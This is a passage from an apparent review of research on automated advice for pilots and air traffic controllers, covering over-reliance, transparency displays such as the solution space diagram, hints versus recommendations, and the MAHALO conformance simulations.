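Trust again rose with the transparency level (F(2,22) = 4.39, p < 0.05), while pilots checked the recommendation less. They looked at the weather report or approach chart behind it 62–65% of the time when they saw the recommendation alone. This dropped significantly, to 28–44%, when they also saw the probability, with or without reasons (p = 0.015). How often they explored other airports depended on the risk.

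| | Recommendation only | Plus probability | Plus written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explored other airports, low-risk aircraft | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| Explored other airports, high-risk aircraft | 73% | 76% | 78% |
| Pilots (of 12) who accepted every recommendation, low-risk aircraft | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Pilots (of 12) who accepted every recommendation, high-risk aircraft | 5 | 6 | 2 |

Pilots who saw no probability explored just as often for easy diversions as for hard ones, which suggests they couldn't tell the two apart. Once they saw the probability, they explored half as often for the low-risk aircraft but just as often as before for the high-risk ones. That looks like a sensible way to divide limited time when an operator has six aircraft to land.

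The paper's results don't support the claim in its abstract that agreement with the planner rose with transparency. Pilots accepted between 73% and 95% of recommendations, depending on the condition, and the effect of transparency was not significant (p > 0.10). Only risk had a significant effect, with pilots accepting fewer of the high-risk recommendations. Transparency may still have an effect, since acceptance of low-risk recommendations rose from 79% once pilots saw the probability. With only 12 pilots, many of whom accepted every recommendation, the test had little power to detect one.

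### What the written reasons added

Showing written reasons along with the probability had no more effect on either measure of checking than showing the probability alone. Sadler and colleagues conclude that the reasons played little or no role in pilots' decisions to verify a recommendation or look for a better one. The reasons may have contributed to trust, which was highest when they were present. The study doesn't show whether pilots skipped the reasons or read them and found nothing to act on.

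One possible exception in the table is that only two pilots accepted every high-risk recommendation when they saw the reasons, compared with six when they saw only the probability. Pilots may be less willing to accept a 55% chance when they also read about a crosswind or low cloud. The researchers did not test this difference separately, and a gap of four pilots could easily be due to chance.

Also, not every pilot learned from the reasons how the planner worked. When the researchers asked afterwards for improvements, one pilot proposed effectively the same decision model the planner already used.

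For high-risk aircraft, the written reasons may not have given pilots the information they most needed. The probability in this experiment describes how hard the landing will be, unlike the confidence figure in an icing display, so an airport with a 55% chance can still be the best one available. The reasons explained why the chance was 55%, but a pilot looking at that number mainly wants to know whether another airport is better. To find out, pilots had to query other airports one by one. Showing the runner-up's probability, say 48%, might have saved much of that searching, but the experiment did not test this.

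### Why less checking could be good or bad

The recommended runway was always the best one by the planner's own risk calculation, so by that standard every pilot who accepted a recommendation without checking it was right. The study therefore can't show whether the drop in checking was efficient or was over-reliance that happened to do no harm.

Suppose that in 1,000 low-risk diversions the planner misapplies a weather report or approach chart ten times, and that checking the source takes 30 seconds and always reveals the mistake. Pilots who check 62% of the time would catch about six of the ten mistakes. Pilots who check 31% of the time, roughly the rate for low-risk aircraft when the probability is displayed, would catch about three but save an average of nine seconds per diversion. Whether nine seconds are worth three more undetected mistakes depends on how bad the mistakes are and how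 little time there is. Only the checking rates come from the study, and the researchers did not report decision times.

Checking might also become easier. The pilots complained most often about the number of menus they had to open to evaluate a recommendation. Many wanted the airport weather on permanent display and the right approach chart to open along with the recommendation. Pilots may have skipped some checks because each one took several clicks instead of a glance.

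Even a diligent check of this kind can reveal that the planner misapplied the weather reports and charts, but not that it left something out, because the pilot is looking at the same sources. In the 2014 study, the planner left out the medical emergency. To catch such an omission, a pilot has to think about the situation independently of what is on the screen.

### Pilots who don't want to judge an aid in an emergency

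The Munich group began by asking pilots what they would want. In *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed three experienced pilots two mock-ups for a flight on which a passenger has a heart attack. One ranked the surrounding airports and coloured each criterion by how certain the airport was to meet it. The other listed the airports in a table, during normal flight as well as in an emergency, without recommending one. It also marked facts that deserved attention, such as a storm near the route or an unreliable helicopter service to the hospital.

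The researchers asked what the pilots would do if the top airport lay in a new no-fly zone that the system had no data about. One answered that an aid that left them worrying about such gaps "occupies me more than taking the decision myself". Another said that a system with so much influence on the decision must be reliable enough to catch such things. Yet the two airline pilots stressed that they never trust anything blindly. In *Resilience Through Appropriation* (2023), Zhang, Storath and colleagues reported the same apparent contradiction from a fuller set of interviews. Pilots would not simply believe an aid, but they also rejected having to deliberately work out how much to trust it at the moment of decision.

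Their position makes more sense given how much work it takes to check a recommended airport. To confirm that it is the best choice, a pilot has to compare it with the others, which is nearly the same work as choosing one. The pilot also has to do this when workload is already high. And because diversions are rare (one of the three had experienced four or five in 12 years), pilots get little chance to learn when an aid tends to be wrong.

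All three wanted to know where the algorithm's information came from and how recent it was, but none was interested in how the algorithm worked. One suggested linking each processed value to the original weather report or notice. Two found the mock-up without recommendations more transparent, because its summary described the problems at an airport instead of how the ranking worked. One pilot said that a crew that followed a certified system could defend its decision in court by showing a screenshot. Storath and colleagues point out that this may push pilots to follow the aid when in doubt.

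These are opinions about mock-ups that the researchers demonstrated over a video call, and Storath and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary. No designer can meet the pilots' demand for guaranteed reliability, either. The proposal that came out of the interviews, which the group calls continuous support, tries to avoid this problem. Pilots already keep a plan B in mind during normal flight, so an aid could help them maintain it by continuously pointing out problems at nearby airports. In an emergency, the pilot would already have a view of the options and be familiar with the system from everyday use. With continuous support, the pilot reasons from the facts to a choice, whereas a recommendation invites the pilot to start from the answer and look for anything wrong with it.

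### Testing hints against recommendations

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, put this to the test with 32 professional pilots, all but two of them first officers, with a median of 2,500 flying hours. Each pilot flew alone in a desktop simulator of an Airbus A320 with a tablet beside it. The tablet showed a map and a table of nearby airports, with the runway, weather, flight time and remaining fuel for each. Four groups of eight pilots had different versions:

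- **Table only:** the plain table, available once the emergency began.
- **Recommendations:** up to three recommended airports, with criteria that an airport barely met or failed in yellow or red. Pilots could edit the criteria.
- **Hints:** the table with yellow and red highlights, available from normal flight onwards, and no recommendation.
- **Both:** hints during normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

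All pilots faced three emergencies in the same order. In the first, an engine failed after take-off from Geneva, and the system recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, which the researchers considered a good choice. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack between Tenerife and the European mainland, and the system recommended Casablanca. The researchers expected pilots to disagree, because four pilots in a preparatory discussion had preferred to stay in Europe.

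In the third scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg about an hour before landing. The system recommended Hanover, which is Hamburg's usual alternate and has good ground connections to it. But the other flights bound for Hamburg would also need somewhere to land, and in the real event behind the scenario, Hanover had filled up. The system had no data on traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that it considered only what the table showed, so a pilot who thought of traffic had good reason to doubt the recommendation.

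| | Table only | Recommendations | Hints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover without considering traffic | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Average time saved against table only, engine failure | – | 85 s | 99 s | 119 s |

#### Decision quality

Only the Hanover scenario provides evidence about error detection. In the engine failure, 30 of the 32 pilots chose Charles de Gaulle. In the medical emergency, 31 chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who had only the table, because it was about ten minutes closer than the alternative in Portugal. The researchers had expected pilots to dislike the advice to divert to Casablanca, but nearly all of them wanted to go there anyway.

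Six of the eight pilots who were given recommendations overlooked the traffic at Hanover, compared with one of the eight who saw only the table. This was the only significant difference from the table-only group (one-sided p = 0.02), and it would narrowly miss the usual threshold after correcting for three comparisons. The difference is still large, and haste is unlikely to explain it, since nobody was in a hurry in this scenario and decision times were about the same in all four groups.

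The highlights and editable criteria were partly meant to make the recommendation transparent. They could not help with the most important error because this kind of explanation covers only the factors the system uses, and the error came from a factor it lacked. Five of the eight pilots in this group began by looking at the recommended airports, and all five chose Hanover. The other three came up with their own options first, and two of them thought of the traffic. The sample is very small, but the results are consistent with the idea that starting from a recommendation narrows what a pilot considers.

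The hints also led some pilots to give a slightly wet runway more weight than they themselves thought it deserved. Half of the pilots who saw the hints chose Hanover, although the system had never recommended it to them. The wet runway was at Berlin, the most popular alternative, and the system marked it in red. Pilots with the plain table dismissed it with a brief comment or didn't mention it. Many of those with highlights also considered it harmless but found the red hard to ignore, and one said that it made them look at Hanover. This isn't over-reliance in the strict sense, since there was no advice to follow. A designer could reduce the effect by reserving red for conditions that would rule an airport out.

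In real operations, a crew heading for Hanover would have spoken to air traffic control and probably learned that the airport was filling up. The researchers told this to any pilot who asked about traffic. The mistake would therefore probably waste some time and fuel, and the crew would have to choose again with fewer options.

#### Decision time

After the engine failure, participants decided one and a half to two minutes faster with all three AI versions than with the plain table. The evidence for a time saving was strongest for the group with both hints and recommendations (p = 0.006) and weakest for recommendations alone (p = 0.066), where the 95% interval runs from four seconds slower to nearly three minutes faster. The choices were almost identical across the groups, so the faster decisions did not appear to be worse.

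The medical emergency was the most urgent of the three, and pilots with recommendations alone decided no faster in it than those with the plain table. Pilots who had both decided 82 seconds sooner on average than those with recommendations alone, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The think-aloud records suggest this was because many pilots with both had already settled on Casablanca in case something urgent happened. Six of the eight used the recommendation to confirm their own choice, whereas pilots with recommendations alone mostly had to check Casablanca from scratch.

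How much preparation helps depends on how well it matches the emergency. Pilots spent several minutes dealing with the failed engine, and by then the aircraft had moved and some of what they knew about their options was out of date. For Hamburg, they had prepared to land quickly somewhere close, but they needed a convenient airport near the destination.

The experiment also leaves out most of the drawbacks of continuous support. The scenarios began a couple of minutes before the emergency, and the pilots knew that one was coming, so they had good reason to study the table. On a real flight, the hints would be displayed for hours, and nearly every flight lands at its planned destination. A pilot might stop looking at the hints, or might look at them and neglect something else. Measuring these effects would take many uneventful flights.

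#### How strong the case for hints is

Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, summarise the experiment as showing that hints led to less over-reliance than recommendations, but the data are too weak to support this. Four of eight pilots over-relied on the system when given hints, compared with six of eight when given recommendations. The test that the researchers used for their other comparisons gives a one-sided p of about 0.30 for this difference. When pilots had both hints and recommendations, three of eight over-relied, and the test gives a p of about 0.16 for the difference from recommendations alone. The data better support the finding that recommendations did worse than a plain table when a factor was missing, but whether hints prevent this is still unknown.

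Pilots using the plain table were slower after the engine failure, but almost all of them avoided the trap at Hanover. When the researchers asked all 32 pilots about the system's greatest benefit, 30 named the quick overview of information they would otherwise have to gather from several places. Every version of the system provided this overview. Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or asked for them, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful.

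The pilots' questions during the experiment also suggest what an explanation should contain. Three pilots asked why the system had recommended a particular airport, and four asked how it weighted the criteria. Seventeen wanted to know exactly what a figure covered, such as whether the time to an airport included the approach or whether the fuel on landing included the final reserve. Precise column labels would have answered most of these questions, while written reasons of the kind that NASA tested would have answered few.

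Zhang and Reicherts also describe a test of the same idea outside aviation, in which people chose investment funds with help from a language model. In one version, people received fund recommendations with a short explanation; in the other, they first wrote down their own plan and then received comments on it. The second version led to slightly better diversified portfolios with fewer trades, but people were evenly divided over which they preferred, and some found the direct recommendations more useful for new ideas.

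Several pilots in the diversion experiment similarly proposed hiding the recommendation until the crew had made a choice. One captain compared this to existing crew practice, in which a good captain asks for the first officer's view before naming a favourite airport, because the first officer will probably agree with whatever the captain says first. Hiding the recommendation would preserve it as a second opinion. The delay would matter little in a case like Hamburg, but a crew with smoke in the cabin may not have time to choose an airport and then reconsider.

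## Displays of safe options for judging a recommendation

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have tried another way to keep operators thinking for themselves, without hiding the recommendation. Their displays show the limits within which any solution must lie, such as the headings that would keep an aircraft clear of all the others. The operator can then pick a solution or check whether a recommended one fits. The approach comes from ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen introduced in 1992 for industrial process control. Unlike the written reasons in NASA's planner, such a display describes the situation rather than the aid's reasoning, so it would look the same without the aid.

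### How the solution space diagram works

The Delft group's display for air traffic controllers is the solution space diagram, which later researchers also used to explain an aid's advice in the MAHALO simulations. When the controller selects an aircraft, a ring appears around it on the radar screen. Each point in the ring stands for one combination of heading and speed. The direction from the centre gives the heading and the distance from the centre gives the speed, so the ring's inner edge is the slowest the aircraft can fly and its outer edge the fastest. A line from the centre shows what the aircraft is doing now. Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017), in *Ecological interface design*, explain how the software marks the conflicts:

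1. It takes one other aircraft and draws a protected zone around it with a radius of five nautical miles.
2. From the selected aircraft, it draws two lines that just touch the sides of this zone. If the other aircraft stood still, any path between the two lines would enter the zone.
3. The other aircraft is moving, so the software shifts the whole wedge by that aircraft's speed and direction.
4. The part of the wedge that falls inside the ring contains every heading and speed that leads to a conflict with that aircraft.
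5. The software repeats this for all the other aircraft. Any part of the ring that remains unmarked is free.

In a made-up example, two aircraft are at the same altitude and 20 miles apart, each flying at 240 knots straight toward the other. The lines that touch the protected zone are 14.5 degrees to either side of the direct path. Because the aircraft have the same speed, a turn by one changes their relative direction by half as much, so that aircraft has to turn at least 29 degrees. At that speed, the diagram marks every heading within 29 degrees of the present one.

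Suppose an aid recommends a turn of 15 degrees. The end of the line for that turn would lie well inside the marked area, and the aircraft would pass 2.6 miles apart. Turns of 30 and 40 degrees would both be free, so the controller could also see that 40 is more than the conflict requires. The diagram does not rank the free options, so the controller still has to weigh the detour against the safety margin.

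### Three navigation displays for helicopter pilots

In March 2021, the Delft group tested a display of this type in a simulator with eight helicopter pilots, who had flown 1,500 hours on average. Five held only a private licence. The pilots had to fly between three targets while avoiding circular areas of bad weather, with enough reserve fuel for four kilometres of detours (Friesen, Borst and colleagues, 2022, *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*). Visibility was 1,500 metres, so they had to plan their route from the map.

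The baseline display showed only the helicopter, the targets and the weather. The second version added a recommended route, the shortest safe one with a single turn. Instead of recommending a route, the third version shaded all the points where a single turn would give a safe route, and drew ellipses around the direct path. Turning anywhere on the smallest ellipse adds one kilometre to the journey, and each larger ellipse adds another kilometre.

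Each course had one leg that these aids could not handle properly. On one course, the shortest route took two turns to pass through a gap between two areas of bad weather, but both aids considered only routes with one turn. On the other, a new area of bad weather appeared on the map, but neither the recommended route nor the shaded area took it into account. With eight pilots and two courses, there were 16 of these unexpected situations for each display.

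| | Baseline | Recommended route | Possible routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected situations solved optimally | 14 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Pilots who flew through the gap | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Pilots who overestimated their fuel for the next leg after new weather appeared | 0 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Overestimates of fuel for the rest of the course, without new weather | 4 of 14 | 0 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

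The top row comes from the paper's abstract. The test statistics in the results section are consistent with 16 optimal decisions with the baseline display and 15 with the possible routes, which would make the recommendation look slightly worse still. The displays differed clearly for the gap (p < 0.01). For the new weather, p was 0.018, above the 0.01 threshold the researchers had set to allow for several comparisons.

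When the new area of bad weather appeared, the recommended route visibly crossed it on the map, and all eight pilots avoided the area. But four of them went around it on the side the line had suggested, which was the longer way. Chen and colleagues had added a row to their table for this case, in which a person rejects wrong advice but chooses a poor alternative. Friesen and colleagues suspect that the pilots still used the line as a starting point, even though it was wrong. At the gap, the recommended route was safe but too long, so nothing on the display prompted the pilots to look for a better one, and one pilot asked during the flight, "Why did I fly this way around?"

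The detours also led pilots to misjudge their fuel. All three who overestimated it with the recommendation had taken the longer way around. On the course without new weather, though, the recommendation helped pilots most in judging whether they could finish, because it calculated the detours for them.

Workload ratings on the NASA Task Load Index did not differ significantly between the displays, but only seven pilots gave ratings, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. One pilot said of the possible routes that "using it correctly causes a lot of workload". The researchers did not measure decision times, so it's unknown whether the recommendation saved the pilots time.

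The experiment is good evidence that a recommendation on its own can make pilots choose worse routes. It is much weaker evidence for displaying the limits. The shading and ellipses had no measurable benefit over the plain map. The experiment also had no version that combined the possible routes with a recommendation, so it can't show whether the limits would have helped pilots judge one.

### What pilots prefer

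At the end, the pilots rated their agreement with the statement "I felt confident using the display". The recommendation received the highest ratings overall, though ratings of the three displays did not differ significantly on ordinary legs. When new weather appeared, ratings of the plain map tended to fall, while the recommendation kept its high ratings even though the pilots could see that it was wrong. Friesen and colleagues had expected pilots to prefer the possible routes then.

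One likely reason is convenience, since a helicopter pilot has to keep both hands on the controls nearly all the time and a ready-made route saves thinking. Most pilots also didn't realise that they had chosen badly, so they couldn't hold it against the display, and their ratings of their own situation awareness didn't reveal the problem. Confidence isn't quite the same as preference, but a designer who relied on these ratings would have chosen the display with which pilots made the worst decisions. Many pilots in the diversion experiment likewise favoured recommendations despite the errors at Hanover.

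### Why acceptance is a poor test

In earlier Delft research on air traffic control, Goritzlehner, Borst and colleagues (2014) tested whether transparency affects people's acceptance of an automated aid's advice. *Effects of transparency on the acceptance of automated resolution advisories* reports no main effect among 12 aerospace students, though the effect of transparency did depend on the geometry of the conflict. The researchers called the experiment exploratory and proposed another with professional controllers and a larger sample.

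Another Delft experiment, *Effect of ATC Automation Transparency on Acceptance of Resolution Advisories*, divided 16 participants into two groups. One group saw the variables behind the aid's reasoning, while the other could infer them from its display. Both groups could preview the recommended solution and compare it with their own. Acceptance and workload did not differ significantly between the groups. With so few participants, only a large effect would have shown up in either experiment.

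Even a clear effect on acceptance would be hard to interpret. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2* describes an earlier project in which some advisories replayed solutions that the same controllers had chosen before. The controllers rejected 61 of these advisories (23.8%). They may have been inconsistent or may have disliked being advised at all, but they can't have been detecting errors in the usual sense. A rejection is therefore evidence of error detection only if the experimenter knows that the advice was wrong and that the operator knew why.

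### Diagnosing advice based on a wrong position

A 2017 experiment by Borst and colleagues met both conditions. It exploited a weakness of the solution space diagram, which needs more data than radar provides. Much of this data comes from ADS-B, through which aircraft broadcast their own position and speed. Field studies have found errors of up to 7.5 nautical miles in the broadcast positions.

In the example with two oncoming aircraft, suppose the broadcast position of one lags 7.5 miles behind its true position. The software draws the diagram as if that aircraft were 27.5 miles away, and the marked area shrinks from 29 degrees on each side to 21. An aid that uses the same data might recommend a turn of 25 degrees. The diagram would show this turn as free, but the two aircraft would pass only 4.3 miles apart. The controller's only clue is on the radar screen, which has the correct position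 and shows the aircraft closer than such a narrow triangle implies.

Sixteen students and staff from Delft took part. All knew the diagram well, but none had worked as a controller. They supervised about 11 aircraft, all at the same altitude, with the traffic running at three times normal speed. In each run, four scripted advisories appeared in turn, each for 30 seconds. If a participant did nothing, the system carried out the advice. In half of the runs, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 miles behind its true one, which made three of the four advisories wrong.

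Every participant had the diagram. For eight of them, the researchers linked it to the radar picture, so that clicking on a triangle highlighted the aircraft that caused it and pointing at an aircraft highlighted its triangle. The experiment therefore compares two versions of the diagram and can't show how the participants would have done without the diagram.

#### Detection and diagnosis

A diagnosis counted as correct if the participant, while thinking aloud, named the faulty aircraft and explained that its reported position lagged behind. In the more complex traffic pattern, the group with the links did this significantly more often (p = 0.046), though the difference would not be significant after correcting for testing both patterns. There was no significant difference in the simpler pattern.

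Better diagnosis did not lead to significantly more rejections. The group with the links rejected somewhat more of the wrong advisories, but both groups accepted many of them. Of the 16 participants, two accepted every wrong advisory and only three rejected all or nearly all of them.

Much of this apparent over-reliance came from the simulator's rules. Participants could not control an aircraft until it had received an advisory. Ten of the 16, including most of those with the links, used the accept and reject buttons mainly to gain control of the aircraft, then steered it their own way. Accepting or rejecting the advice made no difference to them, and the accept button was on top. Some participants also mistook the fault for a sideways error. They judged the advice safe but inefficient, accepted it, and adjusted the aircraft's course afterwards. Because they had missed the real fault, this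 led to more corrections later.

Two of the three participants who rejected nearly all the wrong advice had the links, and they mostly started by clicking on the triangles near the recommended heading. Starting there was the quickest way to find the aircraft that mattered, but the researchers had deliberately not taught it, and only three of the eight discovered it. A short lesson might have improved the results.

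#### Response time and workload

Participants answered every advisory within the 30 seconds. In the simpler traffic pattern with a fault, the group with the links took significantly longer to respond (p = 0.046) and opened more diagrams, although Borst and colleagues had expected the links to speed up responses. Response times did not differ significantly in the other conditions.

Participants rated their workload from 0 to 100 after each run. They rated it significantly higher in runs with a fault, but neither the links nor the traffic pattern had a significant effect. Ratings were fairly low throughout because the participants had little to do between advisories. A working controller would have less time to click on triangles. The participants also knew that position errors could occur, and six of their 16 advisories were wrong, a far higher proportion than a controller with a mature aid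 would see.

### Resolution aids with a view of altitude

Controllers often prefer to resolve a conflict by changing altitude, but the usual radar screen shows altitude only as a number beside each aircraft. A group at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore combined an aid that recommends manoeuvres with a vertical situation display, which draws the climb or descent of a selected aircraft along its route. Like the Delft diagram, the vertical display gives controllers facts they can use to check a recommendation, but it isn't a display of limits because it doesn't mark which altitudes are free.

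Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues first tested the aid itself in *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control* (2016). Half of the 24 participants handled medium traffic and half handled heavy traffic. Each worked without the aid, with a reliable aid, and with two unreliable versions that left either a short or a long time before a secondary conflict. The aid improved performance and reduced workload even when it was unreliable. Participants trusted the unreliable versions less but depended on them just as much. This did no measurable harm in the study, but it is another case in which people's stated opinion of an aid was a poor guide to how they used it.

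*Transparency and Conflict Resolution Automation Reliability in Air Traffic Control* (Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues, 2017) reports that a conflict resolution aid and a vertical display benefited both novices and professional controllers in light and heavy traffic, even when the aid was imperfect. In *Integration of conflict resolution automation and vertical situation display* (Trapsilawati, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the aid improved conflict resolution by 13.7% and lowered workload by 46.4% compared with working manually. When the aid first failed, the situation awareness that controllers gained from the vertical display offset the drop in performance by 30%.

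An aid's first failure is a useful test because people who have never seen the aid go wrong are probably least prepared for a failure. The 30% figure describes performance, so it doesn't show how many controllers noticed the error before acting on the advice or how long they took to respond. Controllers may have rejected the bad advice, or followed it and recovered more easily afterwards.

### Whether operators form their own solution

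The main argument for displaying limits is that operators work out their own solution and so are less influenced by the aid's. The helicopter experiment partly supports this, because pilots who had to find their own route found better ones when something unexpected happened. The Hanover diversions suggested the same. But the helicopter pilots got this benefit with just a plain map, and the display of limits didn't improve on it.

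Borst and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the diagram encourages independent solutions. Participants with the links gave 39 instructions to change speed alone, compared with 24 in the other group, and the researchers think the links helped them see more ways of solving a conflict. But independence can also be inefficient. The two groups together gave 349 commands when 256 would have been enough. Some participants kept trying to improve solutions that already worked, and others created new conflicts on purpose because they couldn't control the aircraft they wanted to move. Operators who see many good options are also more likely to disagree with an aid that recommends just one of them, even when it is right. This raises *f*, the added chance of rejecting good advice, in the break-even condition for explanation displays.

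Operators are also less independent of the aid than they seem if the display uses the same data. In the helicopter, neither the shaded area of safe turning points nor the recommended route accounted for the new weather. In the controller experiment, the false position corrupted both the triangles and the advice. A display of limits can show operators that a recommendation doesn't follow from the data, but they need another source beside it to see that the data are wrong. The radar picture was that source in the Delft experiment, and the helicopter's map still showed the weather.

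A direct test would show one group only the recommendations and another group the same recommendations with the limits displayed, and would include some wrong recommendations. The work in Singapore comes closest, but it displayed a vertical profile instead of limits.

### Clutter and the effort of reading

A common objection is that such displays become harder to read as traffic grows, which is when a controller most needs help. The number of triangles can indeed grow quickly, because each aircraft's diagram can contain one for every other aircraft. A sector with 11 aircraft can have up to 110 triangles across all its diagrams, and a sector with 22 can have up to 462. Many of these would lie outside the ring or belong to aircraft too far away to matter, and the controller opens one diagram at a time. But overlapping triangles can still hide an incorrect one.

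Borst and colleagues raise this problem and designed the links partly to deal with it. The links improved diagnosis in the more complex traffic, which is encouraging. However, the two traffic patterns had the same number of aircraft and differed in how the routes crossed, so the experiment did not test what happens as traffic increases.

In *Effects of Information Availability on Workload and Situation Awareness* (2017), Trapsilawati and Chen compared a simple display with a fuller one in heavy traffic. They divided 30 controllers into three groups and gave each controller traffic with a density of 60 aircraft. One group had the normal radar screen, the second had that screen plus the vertical display, and the third had a four-panel display that showed altitude with position, speed and rate of climb.

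| | Radar only | Plus vertical display | Plus four panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (0 to 100) | 73.7 | 61.9 | 67.4 |
| Correct answers to questions about the traffic | 58.8% | 71.9% | 57.1% |

Compared with the radar screen alone, the vertical display reduced workload significantly (p = 0.02), but the four panels did not (p = 0.18). Controllers with the four panels also knew no more about the traffic than those with only radar, although the panels included the altitude information that seemed to help controllers with the vertical display. Trapsilawati and Chen suspect information overload. They also say that the controllers needed more training with the new displays, so some of the effort may fade with practice. The overall difference in correct answers was not quite significant (p = 0.08). The results also combine runs with a reliable aid, an unreliable aid and no aid, so they show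 that extra information can fail to help, but not that it makes controllers miss wrong advice.

These displays can take effort to use even when traffic isn't a factor. The helicopter pilots found the display of possible routes laborious, even though they had only one aircraft to manage and a few areas of weather to avoid. To choose a turning point, they had to cycle through the ellipses with a button and then point the helicopter's nose at the right spot. Some pilots tried points on both sides of an obstacle before deciding. Others never set a turning point and used only the distances that the ellipses showed, so they neglected much of the explanation the display offered.

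## Explained conflict advice in the MAHALO controller simulations

Controllers may need less help judging a recommendation if it matches what they would have done anyway. The European research project MAHALO tested explanations together with conformance, which is how closely an aid's solution matches the one the operator would have chosen. According to the project's official summary, CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation* (ATM is air traffic management), the project began with the question of whether developers should build aids that work like the controller, aids that the controller can understand, or both. The researchers expected explanations to help most when the advice differed from the controller's own solution.

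### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

MAHALO built on an earlier project called MUFASA. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) reports MUFASA's main experiment, and *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes it in more detail. Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland first resolved a series of conflicts without advice. A few weeks later they faced the same conflicts again with an aid that seemed to recommend solutions. The researchers had rotated the sector and renamed its waypoints, and the controllers didn't recognise the conflicts.

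Half of the recommendations were replays of the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half were a colleague's different solution, which also resolved the conflict. Controllers had 15 seconds to respond. They accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. On average, they took 4.9 seconds to decide on their own solutions and 5.9 seconds to decide on their colleagues'.

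Westin reports that the controllers rejected 64 of the 256 replays of their own solutions, or 25%, while TU Delft gives 61. It matters at least as much for trust calibration that they accepted these replays 18 percentage points more often than the other advice. Both kinds of advice were safe, so the difference came from familiarity and not from whether the advice worked. Westin warns that a personalised aid can gain acceptance and trust regardless of how well it performs.

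Controllers also accepted more advice in heavy traffic (74.6%) than in light traffic (57.0%). Westin suggests that they didn't fully evaluate the advice when they were short of time. This did no harm in the experiment because all the advice was safe, but it would lead to over-reliance on an aid that is sometimes wrong.

### Inconsistency, bias and the display

*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015) examined three possible reasons why controllers would reject their own solutions. Controllers may solve the same conflict differently from one day to the next, they may distrust advice from a machine, or the display may not make the advice clear enough. Nine trainees and five experienced controllers in Sweden took part.

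To test consistency, the researchers had all 14 solve a disguised right-angle conflict four times without advice. All five experienced controllers used the same basic approach each time. Four sent the aircraft they moved behind the other one, and the fifth sent it in front. Six of the nine trainees also kept to one approach. But Westin found that controllers varied in the details, such as whether to turn left or right and by how many degrees. A controller who always sends one aircraft behind the other might turn aircraft A one day and aircraft B the next, so a replay of the first solution could look wrong on the second day. This could explain the 25%, though the follow-up didn't show that it did.

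The test for bias against machines used only the five experienced controllers. The researchers told them that some of the advice came from another controller and some from automation, although the solutions were identical. The five accepted 19 of 20 recommendations, so their acceptance rate could reveal almost nothing about bias. In a questionnaire afterwards, they slightly favoured the advice attributed to a human, rating it as safer and more like their own solutions. A high acceptance rate can also hide disagreement, since two of the five said they had accepted advice they disagreed with.

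The nine trainees received advice on two versions of the solution space diagram, which marks the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict. One version covered only the aircraft's current speed, and the other covered all its possible speeds. Trainees accepted 13 of 18 recommendations with each version. They said the fuller diagram made the reasons for a recommendation easier to understand but was more cluttered. When the advice was a colleague's solution, their median response time was 13.3 seconds with the fuller diagram and 10.2 seconds with the simpler one. This difference was not significant with so few trainees, but a fuller explanation might well cause such a delay.

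### How MAHALO produced its advice

The MAHALO simulations added written explanations and used much more experienced participants. The first simulation was in Italy and the second in Sweden. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, by Bonelli, Borst and colleagues, dates them to the winter of 2021–22 and the spring of 2022. Of the 34 controllers who took part, Westin and colleagues excluded two because of faulty data and analysed 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. The Italians averaged 21 years' experience and the Swedes 16.5.

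Each controller first solved 36 conflicts without advice, in six scenarios that the researchers repeated six times. Four to six weeks later, the controllers returned and received advice from three sources:

- **Personal advice** imitated the controller's own habits. The researchers tried to train a machine-learning model for each controller, but there was too little data and the models performed poorly. They instead analysed how each controller had solved the repeated conflicts, looked for consistent patterns, and built a personal model by hand.
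- **Group advice** came from a neural network that the researchers trained on many controllers' solutions together. It took an image of the solution space diagram as input and chose a turn in steps of about five degrees. The Italian version learned from 720 solutions, and the Swedish version from 1,296 solutions from both countries.
- **Optimised advice** ignored the controllers' preferences. It came from an algorithm in which an aircraft's destination attracts it and other aircraft repel it, as if they were electric charges. A learning program adjusted how far apart the algorithm tried to keep the aircraft and how far ahead it looked, aiming to avoid conflicts with the smallest detours.

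Bonelli and colleagues, writing before the second simulation had finished, describe the personal advice as an exact replay of the controller's earlier solution, but according to the full paper and CORDIS, the researchers constructed it. This matters because the personal models weren't very reliable. Each was based on six solutions to a given conflict, and most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction, and how much separation they left. Every recommendation moved only one aircraft, so the advice could never fully match the style of controllers who prefer to turn both slightly.

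### What the controllers saw and did

Westin and colleagues tested each of the three sources at three transparency levels. At the lowest level, controllers saw only a line showing the advised heading. The middle level added the solution space diagram. The highest level added a written explanation that gave the target closest point of approach, the separation the advice was meant to achieve.

Each controller completed 18 runs, nine with each of two conflicts, one with aircraft crossing at 68 degrees and the other at 134 degrees. A software agent handled the routine work, such as accepting aircraft into the sector and clearing them to climb or descend, and the controller's main job was to respond to one recommendation per run. Controllers could accept it, adjust the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way, or change its altitude. Only the Swedish controllers could reject the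 advice outright and move the other aircraft.

The explanation had no significant main effect on acceptance, agreement, workload or response time. Westin and colleagues had expected controllers to respond more favourably as they saw more of it, but the trend was the opposite.

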